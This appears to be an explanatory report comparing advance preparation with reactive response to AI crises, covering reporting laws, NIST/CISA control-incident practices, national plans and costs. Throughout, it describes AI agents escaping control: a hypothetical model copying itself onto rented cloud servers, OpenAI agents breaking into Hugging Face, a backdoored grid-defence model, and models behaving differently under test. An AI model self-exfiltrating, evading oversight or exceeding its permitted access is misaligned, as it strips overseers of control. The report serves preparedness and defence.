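# Preparing institutions before an AI crisis versus responding as it unfolds

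## What preparing and reacting mean, and which threats are at issue

Governments, AI companies and international bodies can decide how to handle an AI emergency before it happens or while it unfolds. In practice they do some of both, and researchers disagree about the mix. The disagreement is more about who coordinates, who may give orders and who talks to the public than about technology.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an AI company's new, unreleased model copies itself onto computers rented from a cloud provider, a firm that sells computing time over the internet. Who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what law would let it force the provider to switch the machines off? If the copy is also an agent, a system that takes actions on its own instead of only answering questions, it might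 rent more machines in other countries. The provider's staff would see a paying customer, and the police would see no obvious crime. Most governments would also be dealing with a foreign company, because the eight largest cloud providers are all based in the United States or China, according to the House of Lords Library.

Officials could have settled three things before that day. Coordination capacity means the contacts, shared procedures, staff and channels that let separate organisations act together. Here it might only require a telephone number at the cloud provider that somebody answers at night, and an engineer at the AI company with permission to tell officials how the model behaves. Decision rights are settled rules about who may order which measure, on what grounds and under whose review. Switching off rented machines may also take down a clinic's booking system that runs on the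 same hardware, so people will ask who had the authority to order it. A public-communication plan sets out who speaks, through which channels, and how they correct a mistake. In its guidance for public-sector communicators, the UK government warns that misleading information can take hold without such a strategy. Mengesha and colleagues would begin with the inexpensive step of naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis.

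### Incident, emergency, crisis

An incident is a harmful or nearly harmful event that one organisation can handle with its normal authority and resources. A crisis threatens serious harm, forces quick decisions under uncertainty, and exceeds normal authority or resources. The escape is an incident if the AI company spots the runaway copy within the hour and the cloud provider closes the account under its ordinary terms of service. The same escape is a crisis once copies are running in four countries and nobody can find an official with the power to stop them.

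"Emergency" is the loosest of the terms. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's handbook for crises in central government, uses it interchangeably with "crisis" for events that cause or may cause serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, so an event can qualify before any harm has started. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Definition* (2017) of disaster management uses the word more broadly, to also include hazardous events that never seriously disrupt a community.

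Organisations that worry about their own survival use "crisis" more narrowly. EPC Resilience's *How Do Incidents and Crises Differ?* uses a British Standard's definition of a crisis as an abnormal and unstable situation that threatens an organisation's objectives, reputation or viability. The guide adds that pre-planned responses do not usually suit crises. That may well be true, but it works poorly as part of a definition, because plans would then fail in every crisis by definition and there would be nothing left to investigate. A definition based on authority and resources leaves open whether a plan would have helped.

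British planners also sort crises by how much warning they give. A rising-tide crisis, such as a new disease spreading abroad, gives days, weeks or months. A rapid-onset crisis, such as a cyberattack on the health system, gives little or none. The runaway model could be either, depending on how soon someone checks the logs. It is also unclear when such an event would stop being a matter for the company alone. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

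### The emergency-management cycle

Emergency managers describe their work as a cycle. Prevention covers measures that make a harmful event less likely. Preparedness is capacity built before the event to limit its harm. Response deals with the immediate effects, recovery rebuilds afterwards, and what people learn along the way goes back into prevention. Official definitions of these stages differ. According to a comparison in *Findings & Solutions*, the international standard ISO 22300 uses those four, the EMAP standard adds mitigation, and the UN General Assembly's terminology starts at preparedness. The UK government lists eight stages and groups mitigation, meaning reducing an emergency's impact, with prevention.

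*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) splits the response to the runaway model into two steps. Containment cuts the system off from the computers, networks and power it needs to operate. Threat neutralisation then removes the danger, and it has to come before anyone restores the connections because a dormant copy could restart the incident. Recovery must repair the damage from both the shutdown and the AI.

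Every crisis gets a response, planned or not. In a reactive response, people decide who does what, who has authority and which measures to take after the crisis has begun.

In some cases, such as a biological attack, prevention and preparedness are easy to tell apart. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders so that a would-be attacker does not get the material for a pathogen. This is prevention, which SADC's *key concepts*, a glossary from the Southern African Development Community, describes as activities to avoid existing and new disaster risks. Stockpiling antiviral drugs is preparedness, because it does not stop the attacker but may save many of the people infected. UNDRR's *Definition* of preparedness includes stockpiling as an example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, lists both DNA screening and the development of broad-spectrum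 antivirals among its mitigations.

Theft of model weights is harder to classify. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can sometimes run the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to build. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, point out that nobody can "unrelease" weights once another state has them. They conclude that most of a government's preparedness for this threat should be preventive, such as a security lockdown of the data centre when intelligence officers learn of a planned theft. That lockdown is a prepared response if the event is the attempted break-in, but prevention if the event is the later misuse of the stolen model.

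Wasil and colleagues define emergency preparedness as efforts to predict, detect or prevent emergencies, so they pay little attention to the difference between preventing an emergency and preparing to respond to one. That difference matters when weighing their argument, because evidence that prevention works tells us little about whether a response plan will work after prevention has failed.

### Four kinds of threat

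An AI-enabled threat is a danger to public safety or security in which an AI system is the tool, the target or the source of the harm.

In AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI is usually the attacker's tool. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, describes attackers who already use AI to find software flaws, write convincing fraudulent messages and run disruptive malware. In an interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report said that hackers, allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in attacks in late 2025. Less skilled criminals can buy ready-made AI tools for cyberattacks on underground marketplaces, according to the launch announcement of the International AI Safety Report (2026).

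AI could also help somebody design or produce a pathogen. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement in which international experts warned that the most advanced models are reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. The evidence is more tentative than for cyberattacks. Controlled studies suggest that AI helps more with weapons development than the internet alone, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls for larger studies, and researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or experts. In 2025, several companies released models with heavier safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

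The runaway model belongs to a third kind of threat, loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and some consider it implausible. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses a wider definition that requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel, which the UN General Assembly set up, was examining an event of summer 2026 in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People halted it, and the panel does not predict a severe loss of control. But its co-chair Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together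 in a real system. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, US agencies now have a term, "control incident", for cases where the AI system is the source of the trouble rather than the target, as it is in a cyberattack.

False information differs from the other threats because the emergency itself may have nothing to do with AI. During a flood, for example, a fabricated video of a collapsed bridge could send drivers the wrong way. GDN Online reported that the UN panel found people already use AI to generate misinformation. That finding doesn't show that a fake has changed the course of an emergency, so for now the threat is an inference, though a fairly short one.

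Mengesha and colleagues also list the concentration of power through AI as a class of threat, though it fits poorly with emergency management. In one of their scenarios, they found no indispensable government capability and wondered whether the problem called for acute response at all.

### What a responder would notice

These threats differ first in speed. A pathogen spreads by infection, which leaves days or weeks for some decisions. But participants at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

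Responders may also struggle to identify the threat. An engineered outbreak may at first look like any other outbreak. In the exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Incidents can also go unnoticed. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a company that sells security products, cites Anthropic's own statement that a false tip from one of its models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

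Divided ownership is a special difficulty with AI. A health ministry responding to an outbreak can generally call on laboratories and hospitals that it runs or regulates. An AI agent may belong to one company, run on a second company's computers and cause damage inside a third. By the TechRadar writer's count, about half of the agent incidents that four leading AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party. The workshop participants wanted clear responsibilities across vendors for this reason, and the UN panel adds that a local failure could cross national borders.

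Harms also differ in whether they can be undone. Technicians can often restore a network from backups, and a spokesperson can correct a rumour, though too late for people who have already acted on it. Deaths and the theft of model weights can't be reversed. Gruetzemacher bases his whole scheme for loss of control on this distinction. Where regaining control is extremely costly, responders can still act, and what they should do depends on whether the system resists them. In accidental cases, such as automated systems interacting faster than people can supervise, they can end the problem by disconnecting the systems from each other. In adversarial cases, the system adapts to each countermeasure. Where regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless and only measures taken earlier can help.

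### Before and after as a matter of degree

Even a government that has never held a meeting about AI has police, courts and a cybersecurity team, all built earlier for other purposes. Under British doctrine, the response to a crisis should rest on organisations' existing functions and familiar ways of working. If no department is the obvious lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on which to choose and leads in the meantime where necessary. Britain would therefore have somebody in charge of dealing with the runaway model, but that person might not understand the model or have any power over an American cloud company.

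The line between preparing and responding is also blurred in cybersecurity, where a team that monitors a network every day does both at once. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, describes how NIST's guidance once helped organisations build incident response as a new function and now treats it as an integral part of their cybersecurity strategy.

How much this inherited machinery can help probably depends on the threat. Mengesha and colleagues asked whether a competent state could field a given government capability in the time a scenario allows, without specific preparation. For biological and cyber scenarios, the answer was yes for several capabilities. The results were worse for loss of control, where some scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a gap in any one could make the response fail. This is slight evidence,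 because the research team supplied the ratings itself, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, rated each at most twice, and considers the specific results tentative. The general pattern is still believable, since public-health laboratories and cyber agencies already exist, while few states have an office for AI systems that escape human control.

People disagree about how much to add to existing arrangements in advance, and what to add. Those who would build capacity first want to assign leads, grant powers and set up channels for AI crises now, because they doubt there will be time later. Those who would respond and learn expect plans for unfamiliar events to fit badly, and prefer to let existing institutions act on what they learn from a real event. Those who favour general adaptability would also spend money beforehand, but on people and organisations that can change how they work when something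 happens that nobody planned for.

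## What governments and AI companies had prepared by the end of 2026

By the end of 2026, several governments required AI companies to report serious incidents, and American and Chinese agencies had published advice on handling them. Plans that specified who would run the response were harder to find. The most detailed American one was for cyberattacks.

Reporting an incident is different from responding to it. In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government authority. A response plan must also settle other questions, including who acts on the notice and what they may order.

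### Duties to report

The main Western duties come from two EU instruments and two American state laws.

| Rule | Who reports | What, and how fast | To whom | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents within 15 days; deaths within 10; serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 | National market surveillance authorities | 2 August 2026 in the Act as adopted; the EU has been revising its dates for high-risk systems |
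| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days; serious cybersecurity breaches within 5; other harms on longer deadlines | The EU's AI Office | The legal duties behind the Code began on 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours; other critical safety incidents within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable public-safety authority | 1 January 2026 |
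| New York, RAISE Act | Large AI developers | Safety incidents within 72 hours | State authorities | Due on 1 January 2027 |

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company must show that it complies with the AI Act, and can do so by signing the Code or in some other way. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to send one.

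Article 73 probably wouldn't cover the runaway model. It applies to AI systems according to their use, such as screening job applicants, and nobody has yet put an unreleased model to such a use. Any delay to the rules on high-risk systems would in practice delay Article 73 too, because it applies only to those systems. The Code fits the case better because it deals with general-purpose models and lists loss of control among its four main risks. SB 53 also covers models that evade their developer's control.

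All of these deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so a short deadline does little about slow detection. The reports also go to public authorities, not to the organisation that an AI agent has broken into. TechRadar reported that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies.

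China requires incident reporting too, according to Zhang and colleagues. The US federal government has no general requirement like this for AI, though Congress has proposals before it. One Senate bill would require the Pentagon's big AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Another, from Senator Edward Markey, would create a five-member board to investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks, ExecutiveGov reports. The board would have no regulatory powers.

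### Guidance on response

American agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI". An executive order of 29 September 2026 required the change, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order defines SI as the same technologies that the law already defines as AI, so the term doesn't refer to machines more intelligent than people.

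On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices that use the new terminology. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on a task, or the measures that maintain human oversight. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

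"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a hacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and it does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. But a company may struggle to distinguish instructed and uninstructed actions in the first hours, when its only evidence is the agent's behaviour.

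The ten practices, which National Law Review sets out in detail, follow an incident through five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. To prepare, a developer restricts an agent's network access to an approved list, pays special attention to channels through which the agent could copy model weights, and starts a run only when its leadership is satisfied with the risk. To detect trouble, the developer monitors the model, the software around it, the host machines and the network, and places "canaries", traps that reveal when an agent is outside its permitted area.

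If something goes wrong, the developer automatically shuts down the affected agent and pauses similar ones. It saves the weights and logs that investigators will need. People check the key facts, with help from models outside the family that caused the incident. Before restarting, staff verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Three of the ten practices concern reporting to outsiders whose systems the agent compromised, to government and, where appropriate, to the public. Existing legal duties, such as reporting cyber incidents to CISA, still apply, but The Vanguard USA notes that sharing the AI-specific details with NIST and the NSA is voluntary.

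This would help the developer of the runaway model with much of the technical work, but it would help the cloud provider less. TechRadar's writer, who has a commercial interest in the gap, points out that the developer only has to revoke credentials it controls, while an outside company has to find and cancel any access the agent gained to its systems. The practices also leave open which official would take charge if the developer could not contain the model. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could give them some force in court even though they are voluntary.

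The practices build on the NIST workshop, which drew more than 400 participants on 14 May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the workshop's mandate from the White House's AI Action Plan, which was to add AI to existing incident-response doctrine for the public and private sectors. NIST's report on the workshop describes several ways that doctrine fits AI badly. According to ExecutiveGov, isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can reach many tools and connected services. An AI system may also behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened. The records they need may belong to a model provider, a reseller or a cloud company, and participants wanted contracts to settle access to those records before an incident.

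NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its core guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. A second part, which is less certain, would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm, even if the system is secure in the ordinary sense. The second part matters more for loss of control. MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadlines.

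China published comparable guidance a year earlier. In September 2025 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued emergency response guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines set out ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and a four-stage process that runs from prevention to recovery. The categories include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

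### What companies have promised

AI companies have prepared mostly by writing frontier safety policies, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and which safeguards it will add if a model crosses a stated threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a policy and follow it.

Chinese companies have made looser promises. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more joined an updated version in July 2025. They promised to test models before and after release and to fix risks promptly. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, have proposed a framework that comes closer to setting triggers. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets extra protection and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" can face limits on further development or release.

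Zhang and colleagues call all this emergency preparedness, but they compare their interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Most of these policies are therefore prevention, and they don't specify what the company and the government do together once a model is out. The EU Code is a partial exception because it requires developers to estimate when their models might pass the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and authorities could use that estimate to plan.

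### Plans with an owner

The United States reportedly has a plan for a "black-level" cyberattack, the most severe class. Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news story relaying Newsweek's reporting, traces the plan to the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 and to a draft update that CISA released for public comment in December 2024. The draft's six-level scale runs from white, for an unconfirmed or insignificant event, to black, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of government or American lives. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024) sets out how federal agencies, state and local governments, companies and foreign partners would coordinate.

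Under the US plan, federal agencies would coordinate their response to a major cyberattack through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the group as an informal forum. CISA is the national coordinator, but it lacks clear power to direct other parts of government in a crisis. CSIS wants the group to have a physical operations centre, because an attack across several sectors could degrade the communications that agencies would use to organise themselves.

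EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* reports that the White House plans to put cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, and to fold the Office of the National Cyber Director into the new structure. The White House gave no completion date. CISA is growing, with more than 200 recent recruits in critical roles and more than 400 expected in the coming months.

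China has a stronger claim to have planned for AI specifically. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas for monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) concludes from this plan and the national guidelines that only China has a national plan for an AI crisis.

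That seems too generous. As Zhang and colleagues describe the two documents, the first adds AI to a general list and the second tells companies how to handle incidents. Neither is a plan that settles which agency would lead in an AI emergency and what it could order. China does have an emergency law and a long-standing system for assigning responsibilities, so AI has a place in a system that already works for other disasters. But Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparedness mechanisms for AI underdeveloped, and find that current rules mainly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes.

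Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 commits the government to handling AI incidents within its existing general framework for crises, the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework. The framework already has designated leaders and coordination arrangements for each listed hazard, and using it avoids creating a separate structure that officials might never use.

The Strategist objects that AI is not one of those hazards. The closest is a cyber incident, which the framework defines as an event affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. The cybersecurity minister leads the response to cyber incidents, and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates it. If a chatbot helps somebody make a biological weapon, nobody has breached a system, so the cyber team may be the wrong people to respond. The same applies to the runaway model as long as it rents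 computers rather than hacking into them.

The Strategist recommends keeping the general framework, adding AI to it as a named hazard and writing a dedicated plan beneath it. Officials would meet AI developers and data-centre operators before a crisis and agree who may authorise steps such as restricting access to a model. The criticism of how the framework sorts events is sensible, but it isn't evidence that the Australian government would have responded badly. In the OpenAI case, a better plan would have made little difference for the first 84 days, because the company had not yet notified Australia.

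The UK has treated AI mainly as a long-term pressure. Its 2023 National Risk Register classed AI as a chronic risk rather than an acute emergency with its own worst-case scenario, and in 2025 the government moved chronic risks into a separate analysis. The government does have technical expertise in the AI Security Institute, whose first trends report, in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 advanced systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The institute could advise in an emergency, but another body would have to run the response.

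### How 24 countries compare

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, also compared the preparations of 24 countries using public documents up to 31 August 2026. It graded each country on 22 indicators and counted the top two of five grades as "relatively stable arrangements". Around 40% of the countries reached one of those two grades for responding to AI incidents.

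To qualify, a country needed an emergency plan or response procedure that covered AI. It also needed a record since 2024 of running an exercise with an AI scenario or handling an actual AI incident. It also had to show at least one of coordination between agencies, a review followed by improvements, or a record of recovery.

The result is compatible with the claim that only China has a plan, because the standard for passing is low. A procedure that covers AI is enough, even if it isn't a national crisis plan. A country could pass without ever holding an exercise if it had handled a real incident, and without any explicit arrangement between agencies if it had published a review. The grade therefore shows that a government has done some work on AI incidents, but not that anybody has the authority to manage a large one.

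Sixteen of the 24 governments had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks, but only seven had them for cross-border warnings, case sharing and joint exercises, and only six for incident reporting. The test for incident reporting included an official channel, a legal duty and a record of handling an actual incident. High-income countries were better prepared overall.

These figures may understate how much had been prepared, since the assessors counted only public evidence and governments often keep emergency plans confidential. They also predate the American practices of October. But the gap between monitoring and reporting is probably too wide for secrecy alone to explain, because a reporting channel is of little use if companies can't find it.

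### After the report arrives

Even if the developer of the runaway model does everything right and tells California within 24 hours that copies are running in four countries, SB 53 does not let the state's Office of Emergency Services make a cloud provider switch machines off, in California or anywhere else. The office could pass the warning on, but the law doesn't specify who would then act on it. It does let the state seek penalties from a developer that fails to report. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, says that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

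The recipient may also be unready in more ordinary ways. In May 2026 CISA learned from a journalist that keys to some of its own cloud systems were in a public code repository. The researcher who found them had sent nine notification emails without an answer, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). The agency admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". It also had no playbook for this type of incident and had to write one during the response. Replacing the keys then took longer than expected, because CISA's systems were complex and connected to those of its partners. The leak had nothing to do with AI, and one case can't show how other agencies would perform. But CISA would coordinate the national response to a major cyberattack, and it advises others to prepare for this kind of problem.

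## The case for building capacity before the crisis

People who want to build capacity before a crisis argue that prevention will sometimes fail, and that some AI crises will then move faster than institutions can establish authority and trust. They also argue that experts already know which capacities are missing, and that building them would cost little compared with the losses they would prevent.

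These claims are all at least partly empirical. Researchers can count failed safeguards, time how long a government takes to hire somebody, check which agencies have a plan, and add up the salaries. They have to forecast how often large AI crises will happen and how fast they will move. Whether a small chance of an enormous loss justifies spending money today also depends on how much weight people give to rare catastrophes, which no measurement can settle. The argument also holds only if capacity built in advance works during a crisis, which its advocates mostly take for granted.

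In 2024, Wasil and colleagues made an early case for preparing before a crisis. They borrowed from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. Their scenarios rest on five assumptions, including that AI could greatly speed up AI research and that developers may be unable to control the goals of AI agents. They think a threat to national security is worth preparing for even if it is only plausible, and they don't claim that all five assumptions are true.

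Governments face more plausible threats than they can prepare for, so plausibility alone is not enough reason to prepare for an AI crisis. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, offers a reason that should also appeal to people who want AI to develop quickly. It warns that a disaster could turn the public against AI, much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades.

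### Prevention will sometimes fail

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that even prevention that is about 99% reliable is unlikely to contain every failure in a complex system. If safeguards have a 99% chance of stopping each harmful event and face 100 independent events, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This figure is only an illustration, because real failures are rarely independent and nobody knows how reliable AI safeguards are.

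Events in 2026 modestly support the claim. OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, in what CNAS calls the first publicly known incident of its kind. The safeguards failed, but people halted the agents. Any estimate of how often such a failure will grow into something a company can't handle is still a guess.

### Slow institutions, fast crises

The best measurements of institutional speed concern hiring. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) examines how quickly the US government could bring in outside experts during an AI crisis. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) worked on it with the think tank IAPS and the research programme Cambridge ERA. The government would need outside experts because most people with the relevant skills work for companies, universities and non-profits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems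 for the government, had slightly over 20 staff at the time.

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Hiring through an expedited route | 3 to 6 months |
| Secret clearance | Several months |
| Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence | At least 6 months, often a year or more |
| Building access, computers and accounts for a new arrival | A few weeks |
| Choosing a vendor under ordinary procurement rules | Sometimes up to 2 years |

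The expedited routes have other drawbacks. One allows agencies to borrow staff from universities and non-profits but excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. Consultants can come from companies, but they aren't allowed to do work that the agency's regular employees already do. Shares in an AI company create conflicts of interest, and people who are not US citizens can't get a clearance. An employer that lends an expert can call that person back at any time, and would most want to do so during a crisis.

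LawAI compared these delays with seven scenarios it considers plausible within two to five years. In one, a military warning system raises threat levels without the required human checks. In another, a spying agent spreads beyond its test environment. In a third, hackers publish the weights of a model with strong biological design skills.

In the most detailed scenario, a group of power grid operators uses an AI system to detect cyberattacks. Shortly after a foreign adversary invades an American ally, power flows begin to fluctuate, but the system reports nothing wrong. The operators suspect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody planted in the model and can switch on. Keeping the system running may help the attacker, but switching it off would remove their shared defences during an attack. They need specialists who can examine the model within days, so a six-month hiring process would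 be too slow.

These scenarios illustrate the problem well but can't show how common it is, because LawAI chose only cases in which government-coordinated AI experts could make a substantial difference and assigned no probabilities. The hiring times also come from ordinary conditions. Agencies can grant interim clearances that save several months, and company engineers could give some help by phone without joining the government.

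Governments can also create legal authority quickly when they want to. Egan and colleagues note that the CARES Act, the American pandemic relief law of March 2020, took just over a week from the start of negotiations to the president's signature. In 2024 CISA gave federal civilian agencies two days to disconnect a remote-access product with a serious flaw. But it could act that fast because Congress had created the power ten years earlier, and the power doesn't extend to private companies in general. So the claim about speed is stronger for vetted, trained people than for new laws.

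Some failures may happen too fast for any official to respond. For accidental losses of control, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a falling stock market or shut down a nuclear reactor. They would automatically separate interacting AI systems once activity passed a set limit, and people would investigate before reconnecting them. Governments and companies would have to install the breakers before such an event, and Gruetzemacher thinks they could do so now with fairly little political difficulty.

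### What is missing

Many of the gaps identified in the proposals are in noticing a crisis. In a scenario from Wasil and colleagues, a new model makes a company's AI research ten times faster, and some employees fear that it threatens national security but don't know whom to tell. Wasil and colleagues propose that officials regularly interview staff at AI companies, set up a hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and place resident inspectors in companies, as nuclear regulators do in power plants.

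Somani and colleagues found that loss of control poses a deeper difficulty because experts don't agree on which capabilities could lead to it or which warning signs to watch. Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks, and a model may behave differently during testing. People can also modify open-source models where nobody is watching. They recommend starting with a shared definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, then developing better benchmarks, tracking computing resources and protecting whistleblowers.

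Somebody also has to act on the warning. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues noted that the US National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. They proposed an emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. Egan and colleagues propose making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and creating a working group under the National Security Council and the White House science office. Officials would prepare playbooks for particular risks and report to Congress, at first quarterly, on any powers they lacked. Somani and colleagues want companies to have clear rules for escalating a warning, regular training, and containment measures that staff can apply quickly.

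LawAI's most ambitious remedy for the shortage of people is a national AI reserve corps. The government would recruit outside experts and clear them in advance, and they would keep their normal jobs until an agency called them up. They could serve up to 130 days a year under somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules. Former officials told LawAI that civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion about who is in charge, so reservists would train with agencies perhaps twice a year, possibly alongside the large AI conferences. The choice of department also matters, because several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less willing to serve under the Department of Homeland Security. A cheaper option is to keep contractors on retainer and pay them only for the hours they work.

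The proposals also call for practice and for learning from failure. CISA held two AI exercises in 2024, including one with OpenAI, Microsoft and several allied governments, and used them to write a playbook for sharing information. Egan and colleagues want more of these exercises, as well as a review board that could compel companies to hand over evidence. They model the board on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no such power and completed only three major investigations. Telecommunications companies became reluctant to share information during its last inquiry, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

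The authors agree on a good deal, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they concentrate mainly on American institutions and several build on each other's work. The findings of Somani and colleagues are also evidence against the idea that the missing capacities are already known. A government can set up a hotline quickly, but if experts can't agree on the warning signs of loss of control, the people answering it won't know what to listen for. In that case, some of the missing capacity is research. Capability-based planning partly avoids this problem because it starts from functions that many different crises would require.

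### What it would cost

Egan and colleagues propose a budget of $59.2 million a year for CAISI. It would cover 100 staff at about $342,000 each, including overheads, plus $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. According to LawAI, a new Top Secret clearance costs an agency more than $5,000, so clearing 500 outside experts in advance would cost at least $2.5 million.

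As an indication of possible losses, LawAI cites the damage to the American power grid during Winter Storm Uri in 2021, which caused over 200 deaths and tens of billions of dollars in costs. Preparation pays for itself on average if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the yearly probability of a crisis, *r* is the share of the loss that preparation would avert, *L* is the loss and *C* is the yearly cost. With a loss of $20 billion and CAISI's proposed budget as the cost, *p* × *r* has to exceed about 0.3%. One such crisis every 30 years, with a tenth of the loss averted, would be just enough.

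This is a low threshold, but the real cost would be higher. Much of CAISI's budget would go on testing and monitoring, and it leaves out the reserve corps, the time companies spend on exercises and the cost of false alarms. Gruetzemacher also proposes that governments protect supplies of food, medicine and power against the side effects of a large shutdown, but does not estimate the cost. The modest steps look cheap on almost any assumption. Whether the ambitious ones are worth their cost depends heavily on *r*, which nobody has estimated well.

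### The coordination gap

If useful capacity is so cheap, it is odd that companies and governments haven't built more of it. Mengesha looks for an explanation in the leading AI companies' safety policies. Those Mengesha examined are fairly specific about a company's own decisions. They set capability thresholds, name the people who decide, and commit the company to withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards.

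AI developers' policies are much more specific about safeguards than about what happens after they fail. The policies treat each hazard separately, so they have no clear response to a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. They also don't cover a model that copies itself out of the company but fails to improve itself, a case in which everyone would be unsure how dangerous the model is. A cloud provider could learn from a developer's policy which capabilities worry the developer, but not what the developer would do about an escaped model or expect from the provider. Mengesha calls this the coordination gap. Companies, infrastructure operators and governments lack a shared vocabulary for such failures, an agreed path for escalating them, and knowledge of how the others would behave.

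Developers and governments both have reasons to put off preparing for a crisis. A developer that pays for standby staff bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors and the public, so it is tempted to let others pay. Companies also benefit from staying vague about when they would act, because a written trigger limits their managers' freedom and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators. Such a trigger may be too sensitive, so that false alarms damage its credibility, or not sensitive enough, so that harm builds up unnoticed. Governments have a similar problem because voters seldom notice when a disaster is prevented.

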